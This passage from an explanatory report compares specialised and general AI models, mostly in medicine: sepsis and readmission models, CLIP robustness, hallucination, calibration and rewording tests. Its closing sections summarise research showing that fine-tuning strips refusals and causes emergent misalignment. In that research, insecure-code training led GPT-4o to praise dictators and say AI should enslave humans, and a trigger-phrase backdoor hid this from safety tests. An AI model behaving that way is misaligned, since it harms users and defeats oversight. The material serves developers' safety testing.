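To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the pooled score rose but the Indiana score did not.

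Pooling the data may still have helped, since the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. That comparison is imprecise because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases. It would still be a mistake to expect 93.1% at a third hospital.

Shortcuts are still a problem in newer systems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A model trained with a method designed to discourage shortcuts had a 69.1% success rate across four kinds of visual change. This was 11.4 percentage points above the best existing model, though the existing model did better when the background or lighting changed. A comparison model trained on the same altered images, but without the rest of the method, did worse on all four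 kinds of change, so the altered images alone did not produce the gain.

### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use health record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

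In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how Epic's model performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts on 18% of patients. About one alert in eight was correct.

The move to a new hospital explains only part of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

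Epic's definition dated sepsis from when a doctor treated it, which also gave the model a shortcut, because the doctor's own orders were excellent clues. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test that used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. On those data, the model did no better than chance.

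The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three outside studies and found an average AUROC of 65%. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 54% to 72% across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two with the most sepsis. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

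Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version. The table also shows the threshold at which each system would catch 60% of cases, on Epic's scale of 0 to 100:

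| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The second version is clearly better, but it is unclear from the study how much local fine-tuning contributed, because Epic also changed the model's design and no site ran it without fine-tuning. False alarms are still a burden, as a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

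### One health system, four hospitals

A model can also fail at a hospital that contributed to its training data. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* examines ClinicLLM, which predicts readmission from the note a doctor writes when a patient is admitted. The researchers started with NYUTron's pretrained weights, fine-tuned them on 161,773 labelled notes from four hospitals in one health system, and tested the resulting model on new patients from the following six months.

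They also tried three remedies. One was to fine-tune a separate model on each hospital's own notes. Another, for the two small hospitals, was to fine-tune on the notes from all four hospitals that most resembled the hospital's own. The last was to sort all the notes into four clusters of similar patients and fine-tune a model on each. The table gives AUROCs in percent on the later patients:

| Hospital | Labelled notes | Fine-tuned on all notes | Own notes only | Similar notes | Clusters |
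|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6 | 74.0 | – | 70.0 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0 | 73.2 | – | 66.5 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

On later patients at the smallest hospital, the model was close to guessing. A test on notes from the training period would have missed the problem, because the model scored 70.9% on those notes at the same hospital. Such a test would also have supported the wrong remedy, training on similar notes, which raised the score at both small hospitals by about four points on notes from the training period but lowered it on later patients.

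Fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes was the only remedy that worked at more than one hospital. It helped most where the original model was worst, although the resulting score of 57.2% is still too low to be of much use. It also improved calibration at three of the four hospitals. The number of notes did not fully explain the differences between hospitals, since the model did better at Hospital 1 than at Hospital 2 even when both contributed the same number.

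Some groups of patients also received worse predictions:

| Patients | AUROC | Comparison group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 64.8% | Aged 18 to 35 | 80.8% |
| Most severe long-term illness | 58.1% | Least severe | 74.8% |
| Government insurance | 65.2% | Private insurance | 76.4% |

These groups overlap, since government insurance covers most older Americans. People over 60 had more notes than any other age group, so scarce data cannot explain the result for them. A more likely reason is that age and illness predict readmission well. Across all patients, ranking a frail 85-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old improves a model's score. Among older, sicker patients, the model has to make finer distinctions, as the pneumonia detectors did when tested within a single hospital.

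ClinicLLM failed at the smallest hospital, but some moves to a new setting go better. Lang1, for example, lost little accuracy in Boston when researchers fine-tuned it on labels from New York.

### The case for broad training data

If a model fails because a setting is new to it, an obvious response is to train it on more settings. Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, using sentences from hospital notes about cancer, heart disease and lung disease. Their models judged whether a patient had the disease mentioned in the sentence. Models trained on one specialty averaged an AUROC of 92% on that specialty and 83% on the others. Scores rose as the team added specialties to the training data, even though the number of training sentences stayed about the same.

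The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. Earlier image models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, while CLIP lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

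More accurate models usually do better on new tests too, so the team measured effective robustness, which removes this advantage:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the original test

The expected accuracy comes from ordinary ImageNet models. If those that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

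CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images. CLIP differed from earlier models in other ways too, including its use of captions and the size of its training set. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust than the other. Earlier experiments had ruled out size, since training on a random part of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

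Varied training data can help a model in a new setting by teaching it something general, or by including examples of that setting, which then isn't really new to the model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that the second explanation accounts for much of CLIP's success. At least 7.9% of the images in a large web collection were drawings, paintings or similar images, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. CLIP did noticeably worse on drawings when the team trained it on 57 million natural photographs alone.

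Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two effects by training CLIP models on datasets of similar size. They then asked each model to identify objects in sketches:

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
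| The same, plus sketches of some other objects in the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Varied training data with no sketches closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the first row and the last, so variety does teach something general. But it could not replace examples from the setting itself, and it failed almost completely on very crude drawings. Partial coverage did slight harm, and the researchers suspected this was because the model had learned a shortcut, that any sketch must show one of the objects sketched in its training data. The rise to 36.9% with sketches of unrelated objects supports this explanation.

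Tests of more recent systems also favour breadth, with exceptions. In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) trained small text-to-speech models on Bible recordings in 37 languages that have little other recorded speech, and compared them with larger models, including a version of Google's Gemini. They measured clarity by transcribing the speech with software and counting the wrong words. On Bible verses, the best narrow models averaged a 17% error rate, against 27% for Gemini.

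Listeners then rated speech in ten of the languages. The narrow models' ratings fell when the text came from Wikipedia or everyday conversation, and Gemini did better on such text overall. But the best narrow models still did better than Gemini on average across the four languages the team classed as low-resource (Hausa, Yoruba, Shona and Oromo). Gemini, the broad model, also did worse in unfamiliar languages. Its error rate on Bible verses was 41% in the African languages it does not officially support, compared with 4% in those it does.

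### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

Most specialised models start from a broad one, so they might be expected to inherit its robustness. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that fine-tuning can destroy some of it. They adapted pretrained image models to new tasks in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The other trained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into an answer. The table shows average accuracy across ten pairs of familiar and shifted tests:

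| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Training the last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 85% | 59% |

A model with three weights shows why:

prediction = v × (b1 × x1 + b2 × x2)

Here x1 and x2 are two features of the input, b1 and b2 are weights from pretraining, and v is the last layer. Suppose the correct answer is always x1 + x2, and pretraining has already set b1 and b2 to 1. The last layer starts below 1, and fine-tuning only needs to raise it to 1. But in the fine-tuning data, x2 is always 0.

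Training only the last layer brings v to 1, and the model is then right for every input. Fine-tuning adjusts v and b1 together and might stop at v = 0.8 and b1 = 1.25, which fits the training data perfectly because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But b2 is still 1, because no training example changed it. For a new case with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the model therefore predicts 0.8 when the correct answer is 1.

Kumar and colleagues addressed this by training the last layer first and then fine-tuning every weight. The last layer then starts close to its final value, so the other weights change less. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy by 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data. Ordinary fine-tuning could still be better than training the last layer alone when the shift was small or the pretrained model was weak. A hospital that plans to use a model only on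 patients like those in its own records may therefore lose little by fine-tuning every weight.

### Confining a model to one setting

A developer can restrict a model to one setting rather than prepare it for every setting. A hospital can list the departments, types of note and patient groups that its readmission model will handle, and test the model on each, whereas nobody can list everything that people will ask a general chatbot. Broad models also need testing for the settings where they will be used. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-type models with image distortions typical of six real-world fields and found that their robustness varied substantially.

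A thorough test uses patients from after the training period and scores each hospital and group separately. ClinicLLM had an overall AUROC of 73.6% on later patients, even though its predictions were nearly worthless at one hospital. Thresholds also need local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's second model needed a threshold of 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan, so Emory's threshold would catch a smaller share of cases at Michigan.

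The system must also detect cases outside its setting and pass them to a person. Sometimes a simple rule is enough. Epic's second model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out those early scores. But 10% to 30% of the sepsis patients at each site already met the definition of sepsis by then, so a hospital needs another way to find them.

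Other unfamiliar cases are harder to define in advance. One approach measures how closely new text resembles the training text. Khambete and colleagues used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, then calculated the typical distance between the training and test sentences. Models scored lower on text that was further from their training text, but distance explained only about a third of the variation in scores when the diagnosis was clear and almost none when it was uncertain. The team compared whole datasets, and identifying a single unfamiliar patient is harder.

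A check on the input text can also miss a serious failure, because it cannot detect a change in how the text relates to the outcome. The researchers who tested ClinicLLM found that the pretrained model predicted the words in the later notes almost equally well at all four hospitals. Yet ClinicLLM could not predict which patients would return to the smallest hospital.

A hospital can find such a change only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens to patients. This takes about a month for readmission. It is harder for sepsis because the usual definition depends partly on what doctors do. If an alert leads a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant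 change at their four sites.

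## Do specialised models make different errors?

Specialised models often make different errors from general models, even when the two have similar accuracy. For example, medical training has made some models hallucinate less and others more confident in wrong answers. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside its specialist field, such as by making it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

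Accuracy alone does not show these differences. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 20, one outputs "I don't know", while the other gives wrong answers with a stated confidence of 95%. A hospital could safely use the first model but not the second.

### Hallucination in general and medical models

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compares seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks, which cover medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. It defines hallucination broadly, as any output that is false, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence and could alter a clinical decision.

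The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model from Google that anyone can download, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

The researchers conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and strong reasoning rather than narrow training. But their comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the two groups of models differed in more than their medical data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest commercial models of its time, whereas MedGemma is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Differences in size and general ability probably explain part of the gap.

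Other results in the study suggest that training on medical text would not fix most of the errors. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning also significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons, without any new training data.

### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

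An organisation may want to fine-tune a model on questions and answers about its own procedures because the model cannot yet answer those questions correctly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model worse at recalling facts it could recall before.

The researchers used one version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples. Each time they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and divided the known facts into three groups by how often the model's top answer was right.

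The team then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of different kinds of facts. The test questions covered facts that were in none of these sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The table shows accuracy in percent when the team stopped training at the best validation score, usually after five to ten passes, and when it trained for 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
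|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over facts it did not know, the model gave wrong answers to more than four in ten questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. The best training set contained facts the model knew imperfectly. Unlike the easiest examples, these apparently taught it to retrieve knowledge it held only weakly.

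The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy across their runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown facts and the model learns all of them, U is 0.5 and accuracy falls by about 4 points. In a run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

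The model also got worse at other kinds of question. For instance, training it on locations it did not already know made it worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model was learning, more generally, to produce answers that its existing knowledge did not support.

They tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With half the set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, a trade that a hospital might well accept. Additional training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

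The experiment used one model and short answers, and it counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Later work supports the main finding and suggests how the harm arises. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that one follow-up found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so the model may produce them in the wrong place. Another found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar training examples. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta took the problem into account when fine-tuning Llama 3 and kept the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

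These results don't rule out teaching a model new facts. The experiment covered fine-tuning on questions and answers, but a developer can instead continue pretraining the model on documents or keep the facts in a retrieval store.

### Error types before and after medical training

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, April 2026) compared the same models before and after training on medical text, which removes the differences in size that complicate the comparison between Gemini and MedGemma. The researchers wanted a German medical model small enough to run inside a hospital. They used a classifier to extract 7.3 million medical documents, about 5.1 billion words, from a German web corpus, then continued pretraining three general chat models on this text for two passes.

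Continued pretraining weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the team merged each trained model with its original version, using a variant of the weight averaging that Thomson Reuters used for its legal model. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of German medical exam questions:

| Model | Parameters | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
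| Mistral | 7 billion | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Doll and colleagues also had the models write answers to 216 medical questions, and GPT-4.1 checked the answers for different kinds of failure. They compared the original models with the merged ones, so the results reflect training and merging together. In the two smaller models, most kinds of failure became less common:

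| Failure | Smaller Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, omission, overgeneralisation, repetition | Fell | Fell |
| Overconfidence, contradiction | Fell sharply | Fell sharply |
| Excessive length | Rose | Rose |
| Typing errors | Rose from 85 to 125 | Fell from 118 to 41 |
| Mixing languages | Rose from 12 to 207 | No such rise |

The smaller Mistral gained almost seven points on the exams, but nearly all its answers now mixed German with another language. A multiple-choice exam cannot detect this fault because the model only has to pick an option. The training text was wordy, which plausibly explains the longer answers.

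Exam scores were also misleading for the largest model. Its accuracy rose by three points and its failure counts hardly changed, but its written answers did worse than the original model's when GPT-4.1-mini compared them. In the same test, the adapted Qwen2.5 beat its original version 66% to 33%. It also beat the original Mistral Small 31% of the time, up from 9% before training.

These results show that medical training can reduce hallucination in a small model, at least in a language other than English. However, software translated the questions into German, another language model graded the answers, and no clinician checked them. The Mistral result also shows why a developer should read a model's answers after adapting it.

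### Confidence and calibration

A doctor can check doubtful answers if the model's confidence shows which ones are doubtful. The usual measure of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

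ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0.3 × 0 = 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

The ECE is 7 points, and lower is better. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence count equally. It can also be low when the confidence scores are uninformative. This model gets 69% of its answers right, so reporting 69% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of zero without helping a doctor find the wrong answers.

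#### A medical model that saw jargon everywhere

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Meta's general model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one task, the models read a term in a patient's record and chose its definition from five options. The general model was right 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other task, the models judged whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

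The two models made nearly opposite errors on the second task. Only UltraMedical was wrong on 368 terms, and 367 of these were ordinary terms, such as "tablet" and "addiction", that it had called jargon. Only the general model was wrong on 197 terms, and 196 of these were jargon that it had missed. A program that explains records to patients would define ordinary words needlessly if it used UltraMedical, and would leave difficult words unexplained if it used the general model.

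UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. In the groups of answers where its confidence was high, its accuracy was consistently lower than its confidence. Users are most likely to accept these answers without checking them.

To look for a cause, Keng and Sun measured how much each internal component contributed directly to the final answer. Largely the same components mattered in both models, but fine-tuning seemed to have amplified a few that favoured the answer "jargon". When the researchers adjusted the weight of each component's contribution, without retraining the model itself, UltraMedical's score on the second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general model's score fell slightly. This suggests that much of the medical model's error was a bias in how it used its knowledge, but the researchers compared only one pair of models and did not control UltraMedical's training.

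#### Chinese-Jev

Accuracy and calibration can also move in different directions during specialisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese-Jev*, trained a small model that assigns probabilities to a given list of answers instead of writing text. They first trained it on 10 million general decisions in Chinese, such as choosing an answer or rating a review. They then fine-tuned separate copies for medicine, law and finance. The table compares them with Jev, a commercial model of the same kind, and Open-Jev, an open alternative. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in percent:

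| Model | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-Jev before specialisation | 39.8 / 17.3 | 38.8 / 15.4 | 35.4 / 14.4 |
| Chinese-Jev specialists | 87.7 / 7.3 | 60.1 / 17.5 | 64.7 / 11.6 |
| Open-Jev | 73.1 / 2.9 | 44.1 / 23.2 | 48.1 / 10.2 |
| Jev | 84.3 / 5.7 | 68.4 / 8.0 | 78.4 / 3.0 |

The medical specialist was the most accurate model in its field, but Open-Jev was the best calibrated, even though its accuracy was almost 15 points lower. In law, specialisation raised accuracy by 21 points but made calibration worse. The medical specialist was trained on 3 million examples and the legal and financial specialists on 24,000 each, which may explain some of the difference between fields.

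The general version was well calibrated on general questions, with an ECE of only 3.8%, but its ECE was at least 14.4% in each professional field. Developers can often correct calibration after training by using labelled local cases to adjust the reported probabilities. Wang and colleagues did not do this, so their figures reflect the effect of training alone.

#### Opposite changes in other medical models

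The results for UltraMedical might suggest that medical training generally makes models overconfident. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, provide a wider sample. They tested seven general and nine medical models on multiple-choice questions. For the models with close counterparts, their figures on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam show no single direction. The gap here is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence:

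| General model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Medical counterpart | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 91% | +53 | BioMistral | 36% | 58% | +22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 89% | +40 | MedQwen2.5 | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56% | 69% | +13 | Qwen3 Biomedical | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% | 90% | +50 | MedQwen2.5 3B | 40% | 90% | +50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 51% | −3 | MedLLaMA 3.2 | 55% | 58% | +3 |
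| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | −4 | MedLLaMA 3 | 51% | 70% | +19 |

Overconfidence fell in three models, all of which were overconfident to begin with. The two Llama models had started with confidence close to their accuracy, but both medical counterparts were overconfident. UltraMedical also came from a Llama model. Further training may disturb calibration whether it is good or bad, so a well-calibrated model has more room to get worse. Six pairs are too few to establish this, and the developers trained their models in different ways.

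### Answers that change with the wording

A doctor might write "myocardial infarction" where a patient writes "heart attack". A reliable model should give the same answer to both. Alkaeed and colleagues tested this with 200 questions from two medical question sets. They had a language model rewrite each question in ten ways, such as by expanding abbreviations, reordering sentences or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Checking software, two other language models and a clinician then removed versions that might have changed the meaning, leaving 1,761 versions.

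For most models, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. The share of questions affected was larger, because it takes only one rewording to affect a question. Depending on the model and question set, 15% to 37% of questions had at least one version that the model got right and another that it got wrong.

Neither kind of model was consistently more stable. The team compared seven general models with their medical counterparts on both question sets. Only one of these 14 comparisons showed a significant difference in how often answers changed. MedQwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was about 5 percentage points less stable than the general Qwen2.5 on the licensing questions. With 14 tests at the usual significance threshold, there is roughly an even chance of at least one false positive, so this result is weak evidence against the medical model.

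Higher accuracy did not guarantee stability either. Qwen3 Biomedical scored 16 points higher than the general Qwen3 on the licensing questions, but rewording could change whether its answer was right on 37% of them, compared with 32% for the general model. On the easier question set, Qwen3 Biomedical was more stable. Rewording could change whether its answer was right on 18% of those questions, compared with 28% for the general model.

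The kind of rewording had a clearer effect than the kind of model. Changing how the question was framed had the largest effect, and replacing clinical terms with lay ones also changed many answers, especially on the licensing questions. Using abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice had less effect. A hospital that opens a system to patients should therefore test it with patients' own words, even if it already works well for doctors.

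Models often stayed about as confident when a rewording changed their answer, so their confidence was a poor warning of instability. All 16 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had to choose an option without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may be steadier, but Alkaeed and colleagues did not test any.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for building a weapon. Fine-tuning can erode this behaviour just as it can erode general knowledge, so an organisation can weaken it without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

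Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate from about 2% to 89% and cost less than 20 cents.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful, a finding more relevant to ordinary developers. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model's harmfulness rate rose from about 6% to 32%. Llama 2's rose from below 1% to 16%. Alpaca covers many subjects, so the effect does not require narrow data. Mixing examples of safe refusals into the fine-tuning data reduced the damage but did not remove it.

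Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered a later explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A response that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, but fine-tuning can make the model more likely to begin with a direct answer, and it then often continues answering. The researchers preserved more of the refusals by limiting how far fine-tuning could change those first tokens.

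The format of training data may matter as much as its subject. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched harmless datasets for examples whose effect on the model most resembled that of harmful training data. Many were lists or mathematics questions. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, Llama 2 complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones. A developer who removes only offensive text from a dataset would miss these examples.

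### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusals change how a model responds to harmful requests. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, an effect that Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named emergent misalignment.

"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do with a single wish. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Rates were lower on a broader set of questions and in most of the open-weight models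 the researchers tested.

The controls narrowed down the cause:

- **Secure code:** Models trained on similar requests with safe code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- **Insecure code for a lesson:** In another dataset, the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the misalignment did not appear. The apparent deception in the original data therefore seems to have been essential.
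- **Removed refusals:** The team also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests but gave far more misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

Misalignment can also stay hidden. One model was trained on data that contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

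Later experiments were closer to the professional uses discussed here. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 500 million parameters.

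*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, offers an explanation for why fine-tuning on harmful advice has a broad effect. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, including villains, and a model learns to imitate them. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text from morally questionable characters and became more active in misaligned models. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a general character because that fits the examples more easily than learning a narrow rule about one subject.

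The effect was also reversible. About 120 examples of secure code restored normal behaviour in a model that had become misaligned through insecure code.

Ordinary domain data does not necessarily have this effect. The models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did those OpenAI trained on correct advice in fields such as health and law. OpenAI also trained models on mixtures of good and bad advice, and misalignment appeared only when at least about a quarter of the examples were wrong. A few mistakes in a hospital's records are therefore unlikely to cause misalignment, though they can still make the model less accurate. The NYU comparison also found no significant difference in harmful content between clinical products and general models.

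Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so this is the more likely problem for an organisation with clean data. A developer can detect the change by giving the model the same harmful requests and open-ended questions before and after fine-tuning, including questions outside its field. A test of medical accuracy alone would not show that a medical model had become willing to help with a cyberattack.

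## How much sensitive information does a model retain?

A model can usually reproduce only a small part of its training text word for word. That part grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in training and the length of the prompt. A narrow corpus leaves out personal data from the rest of the web, but it can consist almost entirely of confidential records. One model fine-tuned on real hospital notes reproduced thousands of dates, names and other identifiers. Removing duplicates and identifiers from the training data lowers the risk without eliminating it. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model much less accurate.

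### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as the encoding of specific training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model gives those sequences a very high probability. Researchers cannot read this directly from the weights, so they test what the model outputs.

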